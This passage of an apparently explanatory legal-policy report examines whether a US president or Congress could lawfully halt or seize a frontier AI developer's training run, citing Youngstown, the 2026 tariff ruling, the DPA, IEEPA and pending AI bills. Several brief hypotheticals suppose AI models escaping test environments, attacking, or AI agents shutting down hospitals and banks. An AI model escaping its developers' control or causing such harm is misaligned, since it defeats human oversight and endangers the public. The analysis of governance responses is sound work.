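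Two laws allowed the government to seize property under certain conditions, but Truman's lawyers admitted he hadn't met them. They called the DPA's requisition procedure, then still in force, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Instead they argued that a president has inherent power to prevent a national catastrophe. One of the lawyers told the trial judge that courts could not control what a president does in an emergency, according to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

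In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to issue an order must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that Truman's order had support in neither. Being commander in chief did not let Truman take private property to settle a labor dispute at home. Congress had considered giving presidents that power in 1947, while writing a law on strikes, and voted it down.

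Truman lost even though the danger was real. In his dissent, Chief Justice Fred Vinson quoted uncontradicted sworn statements that 84 percent of the country's output of certain alloy steels went into military equipment, and that a strike would immediately cut the supply of weapons. A president could likewise prove that an AI model was dangerous and still lose if no law let him act on it.

The ruling left more room for real emergencies than Black's opinion suggests. Several justices in the majority drew a less strict line between the powers of the president and Congress than Black did, according to vLex's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube CO. v. Sawyer*. Harold Burton gave no opinion on what a president could do about an "imminent invasion or threatened attack". Tom Clark thought the Constitution gives the president extensive authority in a grave national emergency. He voted against Truman because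 Congress had already laid down procedures for such a crisis and Truman had not followed them.

Later courts have relied most on the concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson, who argued that a president's power depends on what Congress has done:

| What Congress has done | The president's power |
| --- | --- |
| Authorized the action, openly or by implication | Greatest: his own powers plus all that Congress can delegate |
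| Neither granted nor denied the power | Uncertain: a "zone of twilight" where the result depends more on events than on theory |
| Opposed the action, openly or by implication | Weakest: only those powers that Congress can't limit |

Jackson thought Truman had acted against the will of Congress. Congress had passed three laws on what to do when the government or the economy needed a company's production, and Truman had used none of them.

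### Iran's frozen assets

The Supreme Court was much friendlier to the president in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). Dames & Moore, an American company, said Iran still owed it about $3.4 million for work on a planned nuclear power plant. It sued Iran in December 1979, during the hostage crisis, and a court ordered that some Iranian banks' assets in the United States be held to pay the company if it won.

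The agreement that freed the American hostages in Iran required the United States to release Iranian assets, end the lawsuits against Iran and send the claims to an international tribunal. Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan issued orders to do this, and Dames & Moore sued to block the orders.

The Court upheld the orders, but not all for the same reason. IEEPA lets a president "nullify" rights in foreign property and "compel" its transfer, so Congress had authorized the release of the assets. Neither IEEPA nor any other law authorized the suspension of lawsuits. The justices allowed the suspension because presidents had long settled Americans' claims against foreign governments, including at least 10 times since 1952, and Congress had repeatedly passed laws to help carry out the settlements.

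Congress stayed silent in both cases, but only Reagan benefited, because Congress had helped presidents settle foreign claims for decades. It had earlier refused to let them seize companies over strikes.

A president who halted a training run could not cite a similar history, because presidents have not regularly stopped private research with Congress's acquiescence. The Court also stressed repeatedly that its decision was narrow.

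### The 2026 tariff ruling

In 2025, Donald Trump declared emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits and used IEEPA to put tariffs on imports from almost every country. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. IEEPA lets the president "regulate" imports during an emergency, and the government argued that a tariff is one way to do so.

The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* on February 20, 2026, that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. All six justices in the majority agreed on how to read the statute. It lists nine things a president may do, such as investigate, block and prohibit, but does not list taxing, a power the Constitution gives to Congress. The government could not name any other law in which the power to regulate something included the power to tax it, and no earlier president had used IEEPA for tariffs.

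The six disagreed about the major questions doctrine, under which vague wording isn't enough to support a claim to enormous power. The Court had used the doctrine to stop Joe Biden from canceling $430 billion in student debt and to block a workplace vaccine rule that covered 84 million people.

Only Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett applied the doctrine to the tariffs. The government had asked for an exception for emergency laws, which Congress writes broadly so that presidents can deal with the unexpected. Roberts refused and quoted Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson did not join this passage because they thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

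Only three justices supported the passage, so it doesn't bind lower courts. But Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) expects it to help people who challenge later emergency orders. Challengers can also cite the student debt case, in which a majority rejected nearly the same argument about a different emergency law.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He thought Congress had clearly authorized the tariffs. He also argued that the major questions doctrine doesn't apply to foreign affairs, where Congress has given presidents broad powers since the founding and usually intends to. In his view, judges should read a foreign affairs law as written, without favoring a reading that limits the president.

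If a president cut off foreign users to keep an AI model away from Chinese spies, Kavanaugh's argument would fit well, and perhaps only three justices would insist on applying the doctrine. An order to stop an American company from training a model in Texas looks much more domestic. Kavanaugh pointed out that the tariffs did not apply to goods made in America. But he has also written that the doctrine does not belong in national security cases, and the government would surely say that stopping the training was a matter of national security.

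### A halt under the DPA

Suppose the president uses the DPA's allocation power to order the developer described earlier, whose early models have already escaped their test environments, to stop its training run. If a judge agrees that the power covers such an order, the president is acting with Congress's authorization and will almost certainly win.

The developer would reply that this is a major question. Stopping the most valuable companies in the country from making their main product has vast economic significance, and no president has used the act for anything like it. Roberts gave both points a lot of weight in the tariff case. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) favor strict limits on dangerous AI, but they similarly think the doctrine means Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could require approval for new models.

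The government could answer that Congress wrote the DPA to let presidents give orders to private companies, so it isn't claiming a new power from an obscure clause. The three justices who avoided the major questions doctrine in the tariff case might also be open to a broad reading of the DPA. Justice Gorsuch complained that they had read broad wording generously in earlier cases, including those on vaccines and student debt.

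A dispute over an oil pipeline gives some idea of how judges read the act today. In March 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright used the DPA to order a Texas company, Sable Offshore, to send oil through a California pipeline that had been shut since a spill in 2015. California had refused to let the pipeline reopen. Sable welcomed the order.

On August 19, Judge Stephen Wilson sided with the government, holding that the DPA "implicitly" lets the president override state law (Goldberg, 2026, *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States*). He also rejected California's argument that the government hadn't given enough facts to justify using the DPA (Santa Barbara Independent, 2026, *Trump White House Trumps State of California in Fight over Sable Offshore*). A judge who reads the DPA this way might also find other implied powers in it.

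Other judges have been less generous. A state court ruled in April that Wright's order did not cancel its own injunction against the pipeline, according to the California Governor's Office (2026), which is fighting the order. In July, Judge Dolly Gee dismissed a related lawsuit by Sable. She described the act as a power to put some contracts ahead of others, and noted that Sable hadn't shown any other contracts that would have to wait. A halt would have the same weakness, since it wouldn't put any contract first, but Gee was discussing priority orders and the government would base a halt on allocation.

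California has appealed Wilson's ruling to the Ninth Circuit, where the government argues that no court may review the order, according to an environmental groups' press release in the Santa Barbara Independent, *Environmental Groups Oppose Trump Administration Order Facilitating Restart of Failed Oil Pipeline* (2026). Patrick Jacobi, a former Justice Department lawyer, told Goldberg that judges don't have to defer to the government's new reading of the act, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies on unclear laws.

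Even if Wilson's ruling survives, it is a limited precedent for halting AI development, because Wright ordered a company to supply more, not to stop. The ruling would be more useful to a president who wanted to speed up AI. Maggie Hall, a lawyer for one of the environmental groups, warns that officials could override any state's laws to help data centers.

### A halt under IEEPA

If the president relied on IEEPA instead, the tariff ruling would weaken his case less than one might expect. The Court struck down a tax, and taxing isn't among the powers the statute lists. Blocking and prohibiting are, and the majority gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what IEEPA allows. It also declined to define the limits of the power to regulate imports. In *Dames & Moore*, the Court had refused to ignore words in the statute such as "compel" and "nullify".

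The developer would therefore argue that its training run involves no foreign interest, since an argument that a president can't prohibit things would fail. Whether a foreign interest exists is an ordinary question of statutory interpretation, and the developer could win it without the major questions doctrine. If a few foreign shareholders were enough, presidents could use IEEPA on nearly every large company in the country, so most judges would probably reject that reading.

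### A halt without a statute

Without a statute to rely on, the president would be in a legal position similar to Truman's in 1952, though perhaps slightly better. Congress had voted against giving presidents the power to seize companies over strikes, but it has said much less about stopping AI training. Government lawyers would therefore argue that an order to halt training falls in Jackson's zone of twilight.

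In that zone, a ruling would depend partly on events. During an attack by the model, the government could cite Burton's reservation about threatened attacks, and few judges would order the company to turn the model back on. If the only evidence of danger was a worrying test result, the president would have had time to ask Congress for a law, and the case would be more like Truman's.

An order to take over an AI developer would be harder to defend than an order to halt its work. Congress has already legislated on seizures, so a takeover would probably fall into the category where Justice Jackson considered presidential power weakest, as Truman's order to seize the steel mills did.

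### Free speech

The developer could also argue that the order violated the Constitution, even if statutes authorized it. Its free speech claim would start from the idea that code is speech. A federal court in California accepted this idea in 1996 for an encryption program called Snuffle, whose author needed a government license to publish it. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine. Its decision isn't binding precedent, and the question is still open.

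Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. That makes sense, since researchers explain their ideas to each other through algorithms and don't read weights. It makes free speech a fairly weak argument against a halt. The government would say it was stopping a dangerous industrial process, much as it might close an unsafe chemical plant.

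The argument would be far stronger if the order also barred the company's researchers from publishing their work. Courts call an order that blocks speech in advance a *prior restraint* and presume that it is unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

A developer would also have a good case if the president seemed to be punishing it. A court has ruled that the Pentagon illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. If a president insulted a company online and soon afterward halted that company's training runs but no one else's, he would risk a similar ruling.

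Reporting rules raise a different problem because they force a company to speak. In November 2026, the Ninth Circuit let California require large companies to publish figures on their own greenhouse gas emissions and on the energy they buy, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Upholds California's Scope 1 and Scope 2 Emissions Reporting Requirements* (2026). But it blocked a requirement to report the emissions of suppliers and customers, partly because a company may have to guess at them.

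By the same logic, the government could probably make a developer report how much computing power it uses and how it protects its weights. The government might have more trouble requiring a forecast of how outsiders will misuse the model. A confidential report to the government should be easier to defend than a public one, because the company wouldn't have to tell its customers anything.

### Due process and compensation

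The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking anyone's property without due process, which normally means a warning, reasons and a chance to respond. Anthropic won on this ground too in its California case. But courts have long let officials act first and hold the hearing afterwards in a real emergency, as when an inspector destroys spoiled food. So a due process claim might get the developer an explanation and a hearing within days or weeks, rather than end the halt.

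The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Youngstown*, Justice William Douglas wrote that the government must pay even if it holds a factory for only a week. He concluded that because only Congress can raise the money, only Congress can authorize a seizure or make one lawful afterwards.

It is less clear what the government would owe for a copy of the weights, but the company would have the better argument for payment. The developer would argue that the weights are a trade secret, which loses value when someone else has it, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property that the government must pay for. The government could respond that it had taken nothing, since the developer still had the original.

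The government might not have to compensate a developer it ordered to halt. The owners of the gold mines that closed in 1942 sued for compensation but lost in the Supreme Court in 1958 because the government had never taken possession of the mines. A developer that sued over chips left idle for a month would face the same objection.

If a seizure turns out to be unlawful, the company may have trouble getting compensated, because officials who break the law aren't necessarily acting for the government. The Supreme Court cited this doubt in 1952 as one reason to rule on the steel seizure immediately instead of leaving the companies to sue for money later.

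### Would a ruling come in time?

A developer that obeyed a halt order under protest could ask a court for a temporary restraining order. Rozenshtein notes that courts can sometimes grant one within days. The judge would consider whether the company was likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that money couldn't repair, and what the public interest required.

The developer could easily show harm. In 1952 the justices accepted that damage to a running business is hard to measure, and the damage from losing a few weeks in the race to build AGI would be even harder to measure. The main obstacle would be the public interest, because officials would file sworn statements, some of them classified, warning that the model might escape again. Many judges would leave the halt in place while they considered the case, because wrongly lifting it might contribute to a disaster, which is worse than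 the time and money a company would lose if the halt proved unjustified.

Winning an injunction might not help a developer for long either. The trial judge in the steel case ordered the government to give up the mills on April 30, and an appeals court suspended his order the same day. The government kept the mills until the Supreme Court ruled in June.

| Dispute | President's order | Supreme Court ruling | Time between |
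| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steel mills | April 8, 1952 | June 2, 1952 | 55 days |
| Claims against Iran | February 24, 1981 | July 2, 1981 | 128 days |
| Tariffs | February 2025 | February 20, 2026 | about a year |

The courts decided the steel and Iran cases unusually fast because everyone wanted an answer. The tariff case is a better guide to what a company can expect now. By the time the government lost, it had collected an estimated $160 billion to $175 billion, and the ruling didn't settle how importers would get the money back. In the pipeline dispute, oil began to flow in March and was still flowing when Wilson ruled five months later. A federal appeals court didn't decide until October 2026 that Trump had lacked the authority to deploy the National Guard in Los Angeles in 2025, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment*.

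A three-week halt could therefore begin and end before any final ruling. The case might then be moot, like those over the undersea cables and Montgomery Ward. Judges sometimes hear a moot case anyway if the same thing could easily happen again and would always end too soon for a court to review. A developer that expected more halts could ask for this. If the government lost, it could issue a new order under a different law. Kavanaugh noted in his dissent that Trump could probably bring back most of the tariffs that way.

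After a halt, the company still has its model and can resume training. Copying the model's weights is harder to undo. Officials could copy them in hours, well before a judge had read the complaint. The judge could later order them to delete the files, but the company could not check that they had deleted every copy, and the government's experts would still know what they had learned.

A developer that feared a seizure would need an injunction before officials arrived. TikTok got a similar order in 2020, when a judge blocked its app store ban hours before it was due to start, but TikTok could get the order in time only because the government had announced the date.

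## What could Congress do if an emergency order were challenged?

Congress could approve the order, grant a new power to replace it, end it, refuse to fund it, or leave it to the courts. Approval would help the president most, because it could defeat a developer's lawsuit even after a judge ruled for the developer. But from January 2027 a Republican president and a Democratic Congress will need each other to pass almost anything. Congress will therefore probably do nothing unless a disaster or a spending deadline forces a deal.

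### Approving the order afterwards

*Ratification* is a law by which Congress approves something the executive has already done. Abraham Lincoln needed it in 1861. After Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter in April, he called out the militia, and in May he added 22,714 men to the regular army and 18,000 to the navy. The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies, but Congress was out of session until July 4, the date Lincoln had set for its return.

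On August 5, the Senate voted 37–5 to make Lincoln's military orders as valid as if Congress had consented to them in advance. The clause went into a bill on soldiers' pay. Clement Vallandigham, an Ohio Democrat, tried to remove it in the House and lost 74–19. Both vote counts are from Voteview, a database of congressional votes. Lincoln signed the bill on August 6.

Congress did not approve everything Lincoln had done. A broader resolution, printed in the Civil War Encyclopedia's *Congress of the United States, 1861*, also listed an order that let a commander in Florida suspend habeas corpus. It never passed, and Congress didn't authorize suspending habeas corpus until March 1863.

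Franklin Roosevelt got Congress's approval much faster. On March 6, 1933, with people rushing to withdraw their savings, he closed every bank in the country. He cited a 1917 law on trade with wartime enemies, a doubtful basis in peacetime. Congress met on March 9 to consider a bill approving his actions. The House passed it by voice vote after about 40 minutes of debate, though few members had a copy. The Senate passed it 73–7, and Roosevelt signed it that evening.

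The same bill, which Congress adopted in one day, extended the 1917 law to any emergency a president declared in peacetime. Presidents used that power until Congress replaced it with IEEPA 44 years later, in 1977.

Quick approval can also do great harm. In February 1942, Roosevelt let the army remove people of Japanese descent from the West Coast. A month later, with almost no debate and no recorded vote, Congress made it a crime to disobey the army's restrictions. The Supreme Court relied partly on that law in 1943 when it upheld a curfew on Japanese Americans.

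### How approval changes a lawsuit

A dispute over Philippine customs duties shows how ratification can affect a company with a winning case. In 1898, during the war with Spain, President William McKinley ordered duties on goods entering the Philippines. The United States acquired the islands in April 1899, but officials kept collecting the duties on American goods. The Supreme Court ruled in 1905, and again on May 28, 1906, that the president had no power to collect them without Congress.

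On June 30, 1906, Congress "legalized and ratified" the duties. An importer, Heinszen, was already suing for a refund. The Court of Claims still ruled for Heinszen because it thought Congress had no power to approve the duties afterwards. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment in *United States v. Heinszen* (1907). It reasoned that Congress could have authorized the duties from the start and could therefore approve them later, and that Heinszen's right to a refund had always depended on Congress not approving them.

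A frontier developer could lose in the same way. Its best argument against a halt is that no statute allows one. If Congress ratified the order, the developer would lose that argument, and the president would move into Jackson's strongest category. The major questions doctrine wouldn't help the developer much either, because Congress would have explicitly authorized the halt. If the developer had already won an injunction, the government would ask an appeals court to lift it under the new law.

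Ratification works as long as a case is open to appeal. In 1921 the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to taxpayers who had already won judgments in the Philippine courts, because higher courts could still review those judgments. The Court held in 1995 that Congress can't reopen a judgment once it is final.

The wording of Congress's approval matters a great deal. Congress had already tried to approve McKinley's duties in 1902, but that law covered only actions "taken in accordance with" his order. The U.S. Supreme Court found that the duties on American goods didn't fit this description, so the law didn't approve them. If Congress approved a president's order to stop a training run, and officials had also copied the model's weights, the company could argue that Congress had never approved the copying.

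The Court in *Heinszen* also made an exception for cases in which other people have acquired rights in the meantime. If a judge lifted the halt and a cloud company then rented the idle chips to a hospital, Congress might have trouble canceling the hospital's contract retroactively.

Government lawyers might claim that Congress had approved the order indirectly by funding the agency that enforced it. Courts have sometimes accepted this argument, but in 1944 the Supreme Court refused to treat general funding for the camps that held Japanese Americans as approval for detaining a loyal citizen. A president who wants ratification should therefore ask Congress to approve the order explicitly.

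Asking Congress to approve the order is risky, however, because judges can hold a refusal against the president, as they did in the steel case. If Congress voted against approving a halt, the developer would cite the vote in its brief.

### Granting a new power

Congress can pass a law giving the president a new power to use from then on, instead of approving an order already issued. This takes longer, but it lets Congress set the limits.

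Roosevelt seized the coal mines on May 1, 1943, during a strike. Congress responded with the War Labor Disputes Act, which gave him a clear power to seize plants and mines but also required workers to vote before striking. Roosevelt thought these votes would encourage strikes and vetoed the bill on June 25. Both houses overrode him the same day, by 56–25 in the Senate and 244–108 in the House, so he got the seizure power with conditions he didn't want.

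In 2001, President George W. Bush created military commissions to try foreign terrorism suspects. The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* on June 29, 2006, that the commissions broke rules Congress had set. Bush then had to ask Congress for new authority, and Congress wrote new rules in the Military Commissions Act. The Senate passed it 65–34 on September 28, the House passed it 250–170 the next day, and Bush signed it on October 17.

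The 110 days between the ruling and the law didn't hurt the government much, because the prisoners stayed in custody. But a developer that won a similar case could restart its training run the same day. A president who expected to lose would need either Congress to act before the ruling or a second legal basis ready.

### What no law can fix

Congress can only approve what it could have authorized in the first place. The Military Commissions Act, for example, barred foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay from asking a court to review their detention. In 2008 the Supreme Court struck down that provision, 5–4, because it violated their constitutional right to habeas corpus.

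A halt raises no habeas problem, but three other limits could matter to an AI developer.

**Free speech.** Even if Congress had ratified an order forbidding researchers to publish their work, a judge would ask whether it violated the First Amendment. But ratification might weaken a claim that the government was retaliating for speech. Anthropic proved retaliation partly by quoting what officials had said about the company. Proving that hundreds of members of Congress wanted revenge would be much harder than proving it of one defense secretary, and courts have been reluctant since *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) to strike down a law because of its sponsors' alleged motives.

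**Compensation.** Congress can make a takeover lawful, but the government would still have to compensate the company. Ratification might even help the company get paid, because the government could no longer argue that the officials involved weren't acting on its behalf.

The Constitution forbids *bills of attainder*, laws that declare a particular person guilty and punish them without a trial. A law that named one developer and stopped only its training would be open to this objection, but it would be a bill of attainder only if it also punished the developer. The law that forced ByteDance to sell TikTok named both, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2024 because it found the purpose was to prevent harm.

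States can't pass bills of attainder either. After a shutdown at a New York nuclear plant in 2000, the state legislature barred the plant's owner, Consolidated Edison, from charging customers for replacement electricity. A federal appeals court struck the law down as a bill of attainder in 2002 because it punished the company for past conduct. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the ban on such bills protects corporations.

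A law that stopped everyone from training above a certain scale would avoid most of this argument. It would also address the problem that rivals could overtake a company if it alone were halted. But Congress would take longer to agree on the scale than to agree to stop one model that everybody feared.

### Ending or restricting the order

The votes on Trump's border emergency in 2019 show how hard it is to end an emergency over a veto. He had declared it on February 15, after Congress refused most of the money he wanted for the wall, and neither attempt to override him succeeded:

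| 2019 vote | For | Against | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House, February 26 | 245 | 182 | Passed |
| Senate, March 14 | 59 | 41 | Passed, then vetoed |
| House override, March 26 | 248 | 181 | 38 votes short |
| Senate, September 25 | 54 | 41 | Passed |
| House, September 27 | 236 | 174 | Passed, then vetoed |
| Senate override, October 17 | 53 | 36 | 7 votes short |

If the president vetoes a resolution to end an emergency and Congress doesn't override the veto, the resolution doesn't become law and the emergency continues. A developer could still cite the resolution in court as evidence that Congress opposed the order. That might help in Justice Jackson's uncertain middle category, where Congress has neither granted nor denied the president authority, but it wouldn't change the meaning of a statute that already authorized the order.

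The House has also found a way to avoid such votes. The NEA's fast track sets deadlines in days, and in March 2025 Republican leaders passed a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count toward those deadlines for Trump's emergency over Canada, Mexico and China. In September they did the same for another tariff emergency until March 31, 2026, by 213 votes to 211, according to Reason's *House Republicans Just Voted To Give Even More Tariff Power Away* (2025). The House rules didn't bind the Senate, which voted twice in 2025 against the Canada tariffs.

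On February 10, 2026, House leaders tried again to block votes on tariffs, but three Republicans helped defeat the attempt. The next day the House voted 219–211 to end the emergency behind the Canada tariffs, with six Republicans in favor, according to CBS News' *House votes to rescind Trump's Canada tariffs, with 6 Republicans joining Democrats*. That was far short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. Nine days later the Supreme Court ended the tariffs by ruling them unlawful.

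Votes like these can still embarrass a president. In July 2026 the House voted for the second time to halt military action in Iran, by 214–208. In *House again passes resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran*, Jalonick (2026) called the votes largely symbolic but a sign that Trump's support in Congress was weakening.

### Withholding money

A spending ban works best when the president needs the rest of the bill. In 1973 Richard Nixon kept bombing Cambodia after American troops had left Vietnam. Congress passed a spending bill that banned funding for the bombing, and he vetoed it on June 27. The House fell 35 votes short of an override, 241–173. But the government's funding was about to run out, and members threatened to put the ban in every bill he needed. Nixon accepted a deadline of August 15, and the bombing stopped that day.

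Congress would find it harder to use a funding cutoff against a halt, because telling a company to stop costs the government almost nothing. It could forbid officials to spend money on enforcement, but a cautious company might obey the order anyway. A takeover would be much more vulnerable to a cutoff, since the government would have to pay for guards, electricity and engineers every month.

Presidents also look for money in existing accounts when Congress denies them new funds. Trump asked for $5.7 billion for his border wall in the winter of 2018–19, and Congress gave him $1.375 billion after a 35-day government shutdown. He signed that bill and declared the border emergency the same day, partly to take $3.6 billion from military construction. A funding ban would therefore need to cover every account the president might use, not just deny new money.

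Congress would also have to avoid singling people out for punishment. In 1943 it cut off the salaries of three government employees it considered subversive, and the Supreme Court struck down the measure three years later as a bill of attainder.

### Doing nothing

Congress never answered Truman's April 1952 messages about the steel mills. When the Supreme Court ruled against him in June, the workers began a strike that lasted 53 days. Truman asked Congress for the power to seize the mills again, but Congress told him to use an existing law on strikes, which he had avoided.

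Congress did about as little after the 2026 tariff ruling. It could have tried to ratify the tariffs, as it did with the Philippine duties, which might have let the government keep the money. Instead, the government paid refunds, which helped push customs revenue to a net loss of $25.6 billion in June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild the tariff wall* (2026). Some members had introduced bills that would require Congress to approve a president's tariffs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed* (2026) noted, but the main response came from the White House.

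Hours after the ruling, Trump announced a 10 percent tariff under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. No president had used that section before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026). Such a tariff ends after 150 days unless Congress extends it. Democrats said an extension would need 60 votes in the Senate and promised to block one, according to Everett's *Messy tariffs send Capitol Hill scrambling* (2026). Few Republicans wanted to vote on an extension, with an election coming and voters angry about prices.

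The tariff expired on July 24 without an extension. By then the trade court had ruled against it, 2–1, and the government had appealed (Glick (2026), in *New U.S. Tariffs Replace Expiring Section 122 Tariffs*). The administration replaced it the same day with tariffs of 10 to 12.5 percent on 60 economies, this time under a law on unfair trade practices. Mondaq's *New Section 301 Tariffs Demonstrate Rededication To U.S. Trade Policy* (2026) judged these much safer in court.

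A president who lost a case over an AI halt would probably do the same and reissue the order under a different law. Switching to another law can also make it harder for Congress to object. Once Trump stopped using IEEPA for tariffs, Democrats lost the fast track they had used to force votes. When he imposed new tariffs on Canada in September under a law almost a century old, senators again had no way to force a vote, according to Everett (2026), *Why the Senate won’t vote to repeal new Canada tariffs*. Congress would also lose the fast track if a president moved an AI order from IEEPA to the DPA.

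The tariff had a 150-day limit, so it ended when Congress did not act. A DPA halt has no end date, so without action by Congress it could last as long as the president wanted and the courts allowed. Because Congress so often fails to act, an automatic expiry date may be the most useful limit it can write into an emergency law.

### The votes from January 2027

Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. They will have 260 of the 435 House seats, with two Louisiana runoffs due on December 12, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota U.S. House district following recount* (2026). The new Senate will have 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Republicans control both houses until the new Congress meets on January 3.

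If every member votes, the requirements look like this:

| Goal | House votes | Senate votes | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send a resolution ending a national emergency to the president | 218 | 51 | None |
| Send him an ordinary bill | 218 | 60 to end debate | 4 senators |
| Override his veto | 290 | 67 | 28 to 30 representatives and 11 senators |

Democrats could therefore pass a resolution against a national emergency over AI within weeks, and Trump could veto it. Just before the election, he said he would become "Mr. Veto", but added that "at some point we'll probably make deals" (NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026)).

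The 2019 border votes, though only a rough guide, suggest that an override would probably fail in the House, leaving the president's order in place. Twelve Republican senators voted to end the border emergency in March 2019. If as many did so in 2027, the Senate would have 68 votes, one more than it needs. But only 14 House Republicans voted for the override in 2019, and the same number in 2027 would leave the House at least 14 votes short.

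The president would have just as much trouble getting Congress to approve an order. With at most 175 Republicans in the House, he would need at least 43 Democrats there to pass a bill approving it, and 16 Democratic senators to end debate. Democratic leaders would also decide whether the bill reached the floor. They could ask for major concessions in return, such as an expiry date, outside inspectors or court review.

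Democrats have two ways around the 60-vote rule, but the president could still veto any bill they passed. They could change the Senate's rules with 51 votes, or they could use budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority but is limited to taxes and spending. A tax on AI companies might qualify, but a law approving or forbidding a halt almost certainly wouldn't.

However, the number of seats each party holds may be a poor guide to votes on AI. Many Democrats want tougher rules for developers and might support a Republican president who halted a dangerous model, while some Republicans would object to interfering with business. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. After a serious incident, members of both parties would face pressure to act.

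### How fast could Congress act?

The historical cases range from three days to more than three years:

| Law | Prompted by | Time until it became law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency Banking Act | Roosevelt's closure of the banks, March 6, 1933 | 3 days |
| Ratification of Philippine duties | Supreme Court ruling, May 28, 1906 | 33 days |
| War Labor Disputes Act | Seizure of the coal mines, May 1, 1943 | 55 days |
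| Military Commissions Act | Supreme Court ruling, June 29, 2006 | 110 days |
| Approval of Lincoln's military orders | Call for militia, April 15, 1861 | 113 days |
| TikTok law | Court order against Trump's ban, September 27, 2020 | over 3.5 years |

Congress was fastest when everyone could see the danger. In 1933, for example, members' constituents couldn't withdraw their savings. If a swarm of AI agents shut down hospitals and banks across the country, Congress might pass a law in a few days, as long as the president and the leaders of both parties agreed on its terms.

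Congress would find it much harder to judge whether a training run was dangerous. The evidence might be classified test results that most members couldn't read and few could evaluate. The president might order a halt the day after seeing them, but Congress would probably need weeks or months to decide whether he was right. Members could fairly suspect him of exaggerating, particularly if he had quarreled with the company before.

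Even when a bill has 60 votes in the Senate, a few determined senators can usually delay it for about a week. A resolution to end a national emergency could take five weeks to pass both houses, even with the National Emergencies Act's fast track, and a three-week halt would be over by then.

Congress has also been slow with bills it considers essential. It has passed a defense authorization act for 65 years in a row, but in 2026 the Senate failed to get enough votes even to begin debating the next one, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). A further problem with AI is that several committees want to control it, and some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own authority.

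A bipartisan group of House members launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November 2026 to help Congress respond faster when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised. The caucus, which started with more than two dozen members, plans to use its contacts in industry and intelligence to work out what happened and advise the rest of Congress. It can't force a company to answer questions, but it could tell leaders whom to call.

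Having a bill ready would help even more. Congress was able to approve the bank closure in a day because Treasury and Federal Reserve officials, some of them held over from the previous administration, had already spent several days writing the bill.

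## Which bills before Congress would write emergency powers over AI into law?

Six proposals circulating in Congress would let the government stop an AI model, but none had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed emergency power. Under the act, the commerce secretary could halt a training run on the day he learned of a danger, but the president could no longer use other laws, such as the Defense Production Act (DPA), to halt one for the same reason.

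| Proposal | What triggers the power | Who decides | What the government could do | When it starts or ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce secretary | Stop or limit training, release or internal use | Starts on enactment; an order lasts 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| SAFE AI Act (House draft) | A "serious and immediate danger" | Commerce secretary | Stop dangerous models | Starts almost immediately; most other measures take 18 months |
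| MONITOR Act | The planned release of any advanced model | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Withhold approval | Lasts until the regulator approves |
| Anthropic's October draft | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A court, at the government's request | Block a model | Starts once the government has proved its case |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident outside testing | Homeland Security Department | Slow down or shut down a system | Rules due 90 days after enactment |
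| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No specific event | Congress, in the law itself | Pause advanced development and ban superintelligence | Pause lasts until safety rules exist; the ban is permanent |

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the House on July 23, 2026. It grew out of a longer draft they released in June. Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an *imminent catastrophic risk*.

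A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives someone help that isn't publicly available with a biological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. It excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

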